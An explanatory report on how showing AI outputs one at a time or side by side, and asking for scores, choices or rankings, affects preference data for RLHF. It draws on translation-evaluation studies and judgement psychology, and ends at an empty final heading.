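# Rating Model Outputs Together or One at a Time When Collecting Preference Data

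## What annotators see and what they are asked to give

Preference data are records of how people judge an AI model's outputs, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer deserves four points out of five. Developers use these records to train chatbots and other generative models, and to decide which of several models is best. The person judging, called the annotator, may see one output at a time, two side by side, or a whole list for the same prompt. The arrangement can change the judgements, what they cost to collect, and what a model can learn from them. Machine translation researchers, who compare competing systems every year, met this problem years before ChatGPT and similar chatbots appeared.

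### From a prompt to a trained model

Most preference data are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method arose because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer samples several outputs from it for one prompt, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Annotators judge these outputs, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from their judgements to predict how good people would think any output is for any prompt, expressed as a score. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

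Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of outputs for some 33,000 prompts. The final step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. It relied on the reward model in place of the annotators, so any consistent error in their judgements could pass directly into the finished chatbot.

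Developers can also use the reward model to score many outputs for one prompt and keep the best. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. A language model can also judge the outputs in place of a person. According to Lambert, academic work finds that preference data from language models perform about as well as human data, while the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

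In all these variants, the "chosen" output is only better than the alternatives the annotator saw, as Lambert points out. It need not be correct, since every output on the screen may be wrong. The label's meaning therefore depends on which other outputs were shown.

### The display and the answer

Anyone who collects preference data makes two decisions. One concerns the display: how many outputs for a prompt the annotator sees at once, a number written *k* from here on. The other concerns the answer: a score, a choice or a ranking. Take an invented prompt, "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?", and four invented outputs:

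- A: "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- B: "Ten minutes."
- C: "It depends on the egg."
- D: "Two minutes."

One annotator with fixed opinions would fill in the possible combinations like this.

| On the screen | Score from 1 to 5 | Choice | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output (*k* = 1) | Isolated rating: A gets 4. On later screens B gets 4, C 2, D 1 | Accept or reject: yes to A, yes to B, no to C, no to D | Impossible, with nothing to rank against |
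| Two outputs, A and B (*k* = 2) | Joint rating: A 4, B 4 | Pairwise comparison: A | The same as the choice: A, then B |
| All four (*k* = 4) | Joint rating: A 4, B 4, C 2, D 1 | Pick of the best: A | List ranking: A, B, C, D |

A and B get the same score, but the choice and the ranking both put A ahead. The ranking also doesn't show how good the answers are, since C and D would still come third and fourth if all four were excellent. These differences come only from the answer format, because the imaginary annotator gives A a 4 regardless of which other answers are shown with it. Whether real annotators do the same has to be tested by experiment.

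Debates about "ratings versus rankings" usually compare rating one output alone with choosing between two outputs or ranking a list. These tasks differ in both what annotators see and what kind of answer they give, so an experiment that compares only isolated ratings with pairwise choices cannot separate the two effects. For example, if annotators agree more often when they compare pairs, seeing output B may have helped them notice something missing from A. But a choice between two options also leaves less room for disagreement than a five-point scale, and annotators don't have to decide what a 4 means.

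Joint rating shows annotators several outputs at once but still asks them to score each one, so comparing it with one-at-a-time rating isolates the effect of the display. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with professional translators, who marked the errors in machine translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They saw one, two, three or four translations on the screen, with the same scale and guidelines throughout. Because the guidelines and interface were new, the researchers measured the effect of those changes in a separate small trial that showed one translation at a time. To isolate the effect of the question instead, a study can keep two outputs on the screen and ask some annotators for scores and others for a choice. No study can test every combination of display and question, because annotators who see only one output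 can't choose between outputs.

Published descriptions often blur the distinction between what annotators see and what they are asked to give. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback into relations between outputs and properties of a single output, which carry more information but are harder to collect. This classifies feedback only by the answer given, so a joint rating counts as a property of one output even though the annotator had the others in view. The word "scale" is also ambiguous, because many projects record a comparison as an integer, where 1 means that A is much better and 5 that B is much better. A 4 in a data file may therefore mean "good" or "B is better than A", and Lambert warns that a comparison recorded this way looks just like a rating.

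### What current projects use

Annotators today are commonly shown two outputs and asked to choose between them. On Arena, a public site for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking, and a visitor who talks to a single model cannot vote. The site computes its ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two outputs' hidden quality values into the probability that people prefer one of them.

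*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) also showed annotators two responses, but asked them to rate their preference on a six-step scale with no tie and a separate option for "neither response is valid". Three to five annotators judged each of more than 40,000 samples. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a forced choice between two long research reports, decided by a majority vote of at least three annotators per pair. The guidelines recommend spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the team flagged and resampled any pair that an annotator judged in less than three minutes.

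Longer lists are less common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had annotators in five countries pick one response out of four, which produced 233,319 comparisons. They say such sets usually contain at most four responses. In *IndoPref*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) used five. Their annotators scored every response to an Indonesian prompt from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and also named the best one. The researchers then converted these answers into 4,099 pairs, which they published as a "pairwise" dataset. Lambert describes a similar conversion in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with scores from a language model. The format of a published dataset therefore does not reliably show what the annotators saw or did.

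Language models that act as judges also see responses either together or one at a time. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, had at least five models compare each pair of responses. It used pairwise comparison despite the higher cost because models that graded responses one at a time often gave similar responses identical scores.

Isolated judgements persist mainly in chatbot products, which often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, and in machine translation, where the standard protocols show one translation at a time. Little is known about how the largest AI companies collect preference data. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the field, and knows of no open model whose developers have released both their human preference data and their collection methods.

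### Measuring the quality of feedback

A researcher comparing rating arrangements needs a way to tell good feedback from bad. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so most studies measure consistency instead.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% in a separate group, and called these rates quite high. Whether they are high depends partly on how often annotators would agree by chance. Two people choosing at random agree on half of two-way choices but only a third of three-way ones, so adding a "tie" button can lower raw agreement. Rare labels raise it. In an example Artstein takes from biology, annotators must find something that makes up about 200 of the more than 19,000 words and symbols in a text. Two annotators who marked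 entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text.

Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares observed agreement (*A*ₒ) with the agreement that chance would produce (*A*ₑ):

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example that carries over easily to preference data. Two annotators judge 100 pairs. One prefers the left-hand output 30 times and the other 40 times. They both pick left in 20 pairs and both pick right in 50, so raw agreement is 0.70. If they had chosen at random at these same rates, they would both have picked left in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the pairs and right in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.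 By the same calculation, the 72.6% agreement for InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if left and right win equally often and there are no ties.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Two judges in one of his examples label ten items with 0 or 1 and match on six. Their disagreement is 0.40, chance would give about 0.44, and alpha is only 0.095. The coefficient works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5.

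That flexibility makes comparison across answer formats risky. For the same judgements by four observers, Krippendorff computes an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. An alpha for scores and a kappa for choices are not directly comparable, and a higher value for one arrangement may come from the formula rather than from closer agreement.

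How researchers process the data before measuring agreement matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which counts large disagreements more heavily. But they had kept only the three annotations per sample that agreed best, and had discarded samples where even those three were far apart. They list this filtering among the reasons for the high figure. The kappa therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is little evidence of how far people agree when they first look at two responses.

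For scores, the mean absolute difference is easier to picture. It is the average gap, in points, between two scores for the same output. Zouhar and colleagues found a gap of 15.9 points out of 100 between annotators who used the older one-at-a-time protocol. However, the gap also shrinks when annotators keep their scores within a narrow range. If they give every output an 80, the gap is zero, but the scores don't show which outputs are better.

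Repeatability, or intra-annotator agreement, is how consistently one person rates the same output twice. In that trial, an annotator's repeated scores differed by 5.9 points, much less than scores from different people did. Repeatability can look higher than it is if the repeat comes soon after the original, because annotators may remember their first answer.

Buyers of preference data often care less about single judgements than about which system ranks highest. Stability measures how closely a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it. Zouhar and colleagues drew random portions of their data, from 10% to 90%, ranked the systems on each portion, and compared each ranking with the full one using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. Four systems form six pairs, so one reversal gives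 (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A more stable arrangement reaches its final ranking with fewer judgements. However, each arrangement is compared with its own full dataset, so stability doesn't reveal a bias that runs through all the data.

Annotation time is usually reported per output, meaning the time spent on a screen divided by the number of outputs on it. If an annotator takes 12 minutes to choose between two research reports, the time per output is six minutes, but the time per judgement is 12 because the annotator makes only one choice. Rating the same two reports together yields two scores.

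### Why agreement is not correctness

Annotators can be consistent and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for valid data but not sufficient, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice". Suppose every annotator always prefers the longer answer. Kappa is then 1, each annotator repeats every choice, a small part of the data is enough to give the final ranking, and the reward model learns to favour padding. Lambert lists length and formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models. A side-by-side display could raise agreement in this way, because it makes a difference in length obvious. Higher agreement in pairs is thus weak evidence of better judgement unless something outside the annotations supports it. Researchers can check annotators' choices against the right answer to a mathematics problem, but a request for travel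 advice has no right answer to check against.

Disagreement between annotators is also ambiguous, because it can come from differences in taste or from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among four responses to everyday prompts, and found that people within every country differed widely in the values they favoured. They had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts so that these differences would stay visible. Wang and colleagues instead removed samples with large disagreements, because they thought the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something. Having annotators repeat a judgement helps to tell taste from carelessness, since a person with an unusual preference will tend to express it again and a careless annotator often will not.

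## Why scores given to one output at a time drift

An annotator who rates a single output has to decide what a 4 means without another output beside it. Annotators compare the output with ones they rated earlier and with their own standard for a good answer. Standards differ from person to person, and the memory of earlier outputs changes during the session, so the same output can get different scores depending on who rates it and what that person has just read.

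### Strict and lenient annotators

To measure how far standards differ, a researcher needs many people to score the same material. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) uses such data from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers compare translation systems every year. For each of six language pairs, the organisers gave every annotator the same set of up to 100 translated sentences, in the same order, to score on a slider from 0 to 100.

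The annotators used the slider very differently. In the English–Japanese group of 17, one person never went below 52, while most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another scored every sentence between 83 and 87. A third used only 13 different values, nearly all close to 33, 67 or 100, while others used more than 40.

Annotators differed in more than leniency, because they often put the same sentences in different orders. The median rank correlation between two English–Japanese annotators was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and correlations between individual annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. In the other language pairs, the median ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. Some of this disagreement comes from how people used the slider, because an annotator who uses few distinct scores produces many ties. The lowest English–Japanese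 correlations involved people who clustered their scores or stayed in the top half of the scale.

Knowles and Lo found, however, that each annotator kept roughly the same range and pattern of scores in the rest of their work. As in the trial by Zouhar and colleagues, much of the noise in isolated ratings comes from differences between annotators, which are easiest to correct when they are stable.

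### The outputs an annotator has already seen

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed adaptation-level theory, an early account of how past experience sets the standard for judgment. In his account, people judge each new thing against a neutral point, roughly the average of the similar things they have met so far. A run of poor outputs lowers that point, so a middling output looks good, while the same output looks weak after a run of excellent ones.

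Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory uses more information than the average. According to Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, the judgement *J* of an item is a compromise between two quantities:

*J* = *w*·*R* + (1 − *w*)·*F*

*R* is the item's position between the worst and best items in the context, and *F* is its rank among them. In *Theories of contextual judgement*, Pollock defines *R* as (*s* − min) / (max − min), where *s* is the item's own value, and *F* as (rank − 1) / (*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of items and the worst has rank 1. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and Pollock puts it at about 0.5.

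Suppose an annotator has an output of quality 6 on the screen, with different outputs making up the rest of the context:

| Quality of the five outputs | *R* for the 6 | *F* for the 6 | *J* | Score on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 18 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 |

The worst and best outputs are the same in the first two rows, so *R* stays at (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. But the 6 ranks above three of the four other outputs in the first row and only one in the second, so its score is 1.5 points lower in the second row. The third row replaces one output from the first with an outstanding one. This widens the range and lowers the score of the 6 by 0.75 points, although its rank is the same.

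Parducci tested the theory by having participants turn over cards to win a few cents at a time and rate how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly amounts near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per win. The first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the formula predicts with *w* = 0.5. If people had compared each win only with the average, the two groups should have been about equally satisfied.

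But people are less satisfied with any given amount when high amounts are common. Parducci lists ten comparisons that show this, including ones of the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when high items were common, by 11% to 42% of the scale's length. So someone who rates a strong model's outputs all day may give a high average score but still rate each middling answer lower than they would among weaker outputs.

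Newer experiments also count against a simple average. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* compared six theories by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary, given what others earned for the same work. When the researchers changed the distribution of the other salaries, the curves linking satisfaction to salary crossed twice. A change in the average alone would move the whole curve up or down. The double crossing contradicted four of the theories, including Helson's. It was consistent with range-frequency theory and with a theory based only on rank, but the rank theory could not explain what happened when the highest and lowest salaries changed.

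Judgements also depend on items that are not currently in view. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) showed the same people different sets of salaries on different trials. They modelled each judgement as a compromise between the set in view and the sets on other trials. By analogy, an annotator who sees two outputs side by side probably still carries over a standard from earlier screens.

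Better labels may not fix drift, because context may change more than how people use the numbers. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often people saw blue stimuli shifted which colours they called blue, as range-frequency theory predicts. But when 90% of the stimuli came from one category, people also changed their ratings of how similar the colours were, in a task that used no category names.

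Colours and coins are far simpler than chatbot answers. An annotator judges an answer against years of earlier reading as well as the other outputs in the session. The effect is probably smaller than in the worked example, but it should go in the same direction.

### The item just before

The previous item can also affect a score. An annotator may anchor on the last score, which pulls neighbouring scores together. Contrast pushes them apart, because an excellent item makes the next one look worse. Annotators may also fall for the gambler's fallacy and feel that a "yes" is due after several "no" answers.

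Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing data from paid online workers. They predicted each score *Y*ₜ from the same worker's previous score and from a reference score for the item, usually an expert's:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁·*Y*ₜ₋₁ + β₂·Gold

β₁ is zero if workers judge every item on its merits, positive if their scores move towards the previous score, and negative if they move away from it.

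Effects appeared in both directions. In one task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. Among those who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169, which means the odds of a "yes" were about 16% lower after a "yes" than after a "no". In another task, workers said which of two events came first, and β₁ was −0.567, or odds about 43% lower. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy would both lower the odds in this way, and binary labels cannot distinguish between them.

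When workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, β₁ was positive, meaning that scores tended to move toward the previous score. The data covered 12 sets of 100 sentences, with at least 15 workers per set. β₁ was only 0.030 among reliable workers, compared with 0.192 among workers who failed the quality checks. A slider may encourage people to start from the last score and adjust it, whereas yes-or-no questions may lead them to alternate between answers. When workers rated emotions in news headlines, with six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next, the reliable workers showed no significant effect.

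The worst case is larger than a coefficient of 0.03 suggests. Sentences that followed a low-scoring translation scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a high-scoring one. For an annotator whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 3.6 points out of 100. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order. The gap is also unlikely to come only from individuals growing stricter or more lenient during a session, since such changes should mostly cancel out across 15 people. The effect faded with practice, with β₁ falling from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last.

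Mathur and colleagues expect little harm to rankings of whole systems, because each system's outputs are rated after good and bad translations about equally often. The scores of individual translations are still biased, which is a more serious problem for preference data because a reward model learns from individual outputs.

Knowles and Lo found a similar pull in the 2022 translation data. To catch careless annotators, the organisers had repeated some documents after replacing words in some of the sentences with random text. The other sentences were unchanged, so each had two scores from the same person. Unchanged sentences that came after a damaged one scored 1.9 points lower on average than in the original document, across 8,924 pairs of scores. Those that came before any damage scored 0.26 points higher, across 2,378 pairs. The most common change was zero in both cases, so a minority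 of scores produced the drop. The drop did not appear for English–Japanese, and 2021 data showed no significant difference. It is also not purely an error of judgement, since a sentence can be worse in a document that is no longer coherent.

Beck et al. (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, likewise found that annotators' judgements change with the order in which they see items.

### Separate judgements on a shared page

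Many projects put several items on one page to save time, then treat the labels as if workers had judged each item alone. Zhuang and Young (2015) tested this assumption on LinkedIn comments in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*. Workers saw up to five comments on the same post and flagged inappropriate ones, such as advertising or bare links. The researchers placed the same comment in batches with different neighbours and compared the workers' labels with those of trained staff.

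Workers were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment when the batch contained another inappropriate one. They were also more likely to flag an acceptable comment by mistake when the batch contained two or more inappropriate ones. In one case, they accepted a comment with a video link when every comment in the batch had a link, but flagged the identical comment when no other comment in the batch had one.

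Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015) modelled this behaviour in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*. In their model, a worker either judges every comment in a batch independently or ranks the comments from most to least objectionable and flags the top few, based on roughly how many bad comments the worker expects in a batch. On the LinkedIn data, they estimated the probability of independent judgement at 0.79, so workers compared comments in about one batch in five. Workers flagged no comments in more than 60% of those batches and one comment in about 25%.

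The model explains why inappropriate comments are missed when they appear together. It doesn't explain why acceptable comments are judged more harshly among inappropriate ones, because a ranking by inappropriateness would still place them below the worse comments. The 0.79 estimate therefore depends on an incomplete model.

The correction still identified 87% of the inappropriate comments, compared with less than 80% for a majority vote, and 93% of the comments it flagged were inappropriate. In simulated data, collecting more judgements per item made the majority vote worse, because the additional workers shared the same bias.

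### Standardising each annotator's scores

The usual remedy for leniency is to replace each score *x* with a standardised score, or *z*-score:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the annotator's mean score and σ is the standard deviation. If a lenient annotator has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, a 90 becomes 1. For a stricter annotator with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a 70 also becomes 1. The formula corrects for differences in average and spread but doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so it can't make scores from someone who mostly uses the two extremes comparable with scores from someone who uses the middle.

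Standardising each annotator's scores also assumes that the annotators saw equally good outputs. Suppose two annotators have identical standards, are unaffected by context, and give every output its true quality. One rates outputs worth 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, and the other rates outputs worth 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The means are 5 and 7, and both standard deviations are 2.83. Standardising turns the first annotator's 6 into +0.35 and the second's into −0.35, even though the two outputs are equally good. It also removes the real difference in average quality between the two lists.

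If the annotators do follow range-frequency theory, standardising moves their scores further apart. Their raw scores for the 6 are 4.75 and 3.25, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and standardising increases the gap to about 1.1.

Organisers of translation evaluations ran into this problem when they began to show annotators sentences within their documents. An annotator who scores 200 sentences in passages of ten sees only 20 passages, perhaps none from some of the competing systems. The organisers also sometimes computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each set of 100 to 200 sentences, so the same raw score from one annotator could be standardised to different values in different sets. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between raw and standardised scores was above 0.9 for most annotators but as low as 0.76 for some.

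They recommend instead having every annotator score a common set of calibration items, then using those scores to calculate the μ and σ applied to all of that person's work. Because everyone rates the same items, differences in μ and σ come from the annotators and not from the outputs. Scoring the set first also gives annotators a shared idea of the range of quality to expect, which in range-frequency terms means they start with the same context.

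Calibration takes up a smaller share of the work when each annotator goes on to score more sentences. The median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 sentences after a calibration set of 100, so the set made up less than 3% of the work. The median English–Japanese annotator scored 800, so it made up 11%. The set also has to cover the full range of quality, and nobody knows how far annotators' standards shift later if the material changes. Project managers can also use the set to screen out unusual annotators, but this may remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of two dialects.

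### Changing the task

Descriptions on a rating scale are meant to give all annotators the same standard from the start. The 2022 slider had seven tick marks, four with short descriptions ranging from "Nonsense/No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". Some annotators placed nearly all their scores at or near the ticks, while others used the whole slider, so the organisers averaged what were in effect seven-point ratings with 100-point ones. In earlier years, when the slider had five ticks and no descriptions, the annotators who clustered their scores did so around those five. Knowles and Lo think both ways of using the slider were reasonable readings of the instructions, and suggest telling annotators explicitly how to use the scale or showing them scored examples.

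Most projects randomise the items once and give every annotator the same list, which is why 15 workers could share one bias. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each annotator, so that the previous item's effect on a score becomes noise that averages out over several people. This doesn't help when only one person rates an output.

Some material is also hard to shuffle, because a sentence in a document or a reply in a long conversation may make sense only in its place. Knowles and Lo cite an experiment with English–Russian subtitles in which 7% of sentence pairs looked good when each sentence was judged alone but bad when the two were judged together. They also cite a comparison in which annotators agreed most when they scored shuffled single sentences, possibly because they accepted errors they would have noticed in context.

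Finally, annotators can revise their earlier scores. Knowles and Lo describe research in which an interface that showed a whole document and allowed such changes improved agreement over one that showed a sentence at a time, with some signs of greater fatigue and longer annotation times. But annotators rarely changed a score, so the gain may have come mostly from seeing the rest of the document.

A project can require a second pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley and colleagues at Google add one to a method in which experts mark each error in a translation and its severity. The same expert or another one then reviews the marks and corrects, deletes or adds to them. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, this gave better annotations without doubling the cost. But the first marks can anchor the reviewer, who may keep a doubtful one because it is already there.

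## What changes when outputs are judged side by side

An annotator who sees two outputs for the same prompt can compare them directly. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, and they call judging one option with no alternative in view separate evaluation. For some pairs of options, the two methods produce opposite preferences. People who see both options prefer A, but when each person sees only one, those who see B value it more highly than those who see A value A.

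*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews the early experiments. In one, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour, either for $600 to themselves and $800 to the neighbour or for $500 each. When choosing between the two settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but 71% rated the equal one higher when they rated settlements one at a time. The experimenters had also changed the question from a choice to a rating, so the reversal could have come from that or from showing the settlements separately.

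### Properties that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked every participant how much they would pay and varied only whether they saw one option or two. The table gives the average answers from three of his experiments, including two he published later.

| Option X | Option Y | Seen together (X, Y) | Seen alone (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with more experience, lower grades | Programmer with less experience, higher grades | $33,200, $31,200 | $26,800, $32,700 |
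| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $1.85, $1.56 | $1.66, $2.26 |
| Dinner set with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | Dinner set with 24 intact pieces | $32.03, $29.70 | $23.25, $32.69 |

In the hiring experiment, 112 students imagined needing someone to program in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered much more.

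Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that a property has little effect on a separate judgement when people don't know its usual values, so they rely on a more familiar property. The students knew what a 4.9 average meant at their own university, but not whether 70 KY programs was a lot. When Hsee asked how good an idea they had of each, from 1 (none) to 4 (a clear one), the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. People who see both candidates together can tell that 70 programs is seven times as many as 10, so they give experience more weight.

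If this is right, telling people about the scale should work as well as showing them a second option. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%, which means worse sound. People who saw both would pay $228 for the better-sounding player and $204 for the other. People who saw only one would pay $212 for the better-sounding player or $256 for the other. The reversal disappeared when he told other participants that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. They would pay more for the better-sounding player whether they saw both ($222 versus $186) or only one ($222 versus $177).

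Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average of 5.13 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave averages of 3.04 and 8.30. Those who knew only that the average score was 1,250 distinguished applicants above it from those below it, but made little distinction within either group. Annotators who rate outputs one at a time may therefore give nearly identical ratings because they can't tell how good a value is, even if they care about the property.

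The evidence that judging options side by side changes the weight people give to different attributes is stronger than the evidence that it always reverses their preferences. In the hiring experiment, the preference for the experienced candidate in joint evaluation was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.1), but the shift in preference between separate and joint evaluation clearly was.

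The question people are asked also affects their preferences. Hsee and colleagues cite experiments by Nowlis and Simonson that showed people several products together and varied only the question. People who had to choose favoured cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear*, by contrast, preferences between risky and safer gambles depended on how the gambles were displayed, whether people chose a gamble or set a price for it. Comparing isolated ratings with pairwise choices changes both the display and the question, so the two effects may add up or cancel out.

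### When less looks like more

Each candidate had a strength the other lacked, as did each CD player, so neither ranking was plainly wrong. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) includes a study in which one option was clearly better. Hsee showed 69 students drawings of ice cream servings from a beach vendor. One serving was 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other was 7 ounces heaped above the rim of a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving were willing to pay 60 cents more for the smaller one, probably because it's easier to see that a cup isn't full than to know what 8 ounces of ice cream should cost. Students who saw both drawings were willing to pay more for the larger serving.

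The dinner sets are closer to a long answer with some faults. The smaller set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all intact. The larger set had all of these plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set, but students who saw only the larger set were willing to pay over $9 less than students who saw only the smaller one.

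By analogy, an annotator who rates each answer alone might give a lower rating to one with 31 useful suggestions and nine poor ones than to one with 24 useful suggestions and no poor ones. The lower rating could be right, because a bad suggestion can be harder to recognise than a broken saucer, and a reader may follow it before finding out that it is bad.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 participants. The surprising preference for the smaller option in separate evaluation replicated. It was 0.76 standard deviations for the dinner set, compared with 0.97 in the original, and 0.32 for the ice cream, compared with 0.74. The expected preference for the larger option in joint evaluation fell from 0.92 to 0.33 for the ice cream and from 0.37 to 0.09 for the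 dinner set, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The joint figures come from slightly different formulas, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the abstract of a talk on the same data, suggests that the proposed mechanism may therefore lack support. This concern is fair for the dinner sets, where comparison seems to have removed the penalty for the broken pieces without making people value the extra ones, perhaps because six cups and one saucer aren't worth much. But the replication didn't include the CD player experiment, which tests the mechanism more directly because Hsee changed what people knew about one property and kept the options the same.

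### A fluent error beside a plain correct answer

Teaching evaluations are a closer parallel to ratings of chatbot answers. Hsee and colleagues quote the psychologist Herbert Marsh on experiments in which students rated slick lecturers who said little above dull ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness without a direct comparison because they have heard many speakers, but don't know how much a lecture ought to cover. He predicted that students who compared the two kinds of lecture would take more notice of content.

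An invented pair of chatbot outputs illustrates how the same mechanism could work, though it isn't evidence that annotators behave this way. Both outputs answer the prompt "How long is the River Severn?" The correct length is about 354 kilometres.

- A: "The Severn, Britain's longest river, winds for some 270 kilometres from the Welsh mountains past Shrewsbury, Worcester and Gloucester to the sea."
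- B: "The Severn is 354 kilometres long."

Suppose that an annotator's score is the average of two marks from 1 to 5, one for style and one for accuracy.

An annotator who sees only A gives it 5 for style. A length of 270 kilometres sounds plausible for a British river, so the annotator sees no reason to check it and gives a neutral 3 for accuracy, for a score of 4. An annotator who sees only B gives it 3 for style because it is curt, and also a neutral 3 for accuracy because 354 sounds just as plausible. B's score is 3, lower than A's, even though A is wrong.

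With A and B side by side, the annotator notices that the figures can't both be right, looks the river up, and changes the accuracy ratings to 1 for A and 5 for B. The overall scores are now 3 for A and 4 for B, so the correct answer ranks higher.

The result depends on the annotator looking up the figure. Hsee and colleagues assume people know whether a higher or lower number is better, as they do with ounces of ice cream or dictionary entries. Nobody can tell from two river lengths which one is right. An annotator who notices the conflict but doesn't check has no reason to change either accuracy mark, so A also wins side by side. If both outputs gave 270 kilometres, the annotator might even trust the figure more. But an annotator who sees only A and has a reference answer would catch the mistake, just as people who knew the range of distortion ratings could judge one CD player alone.

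### Differences that only a comparison makes visible

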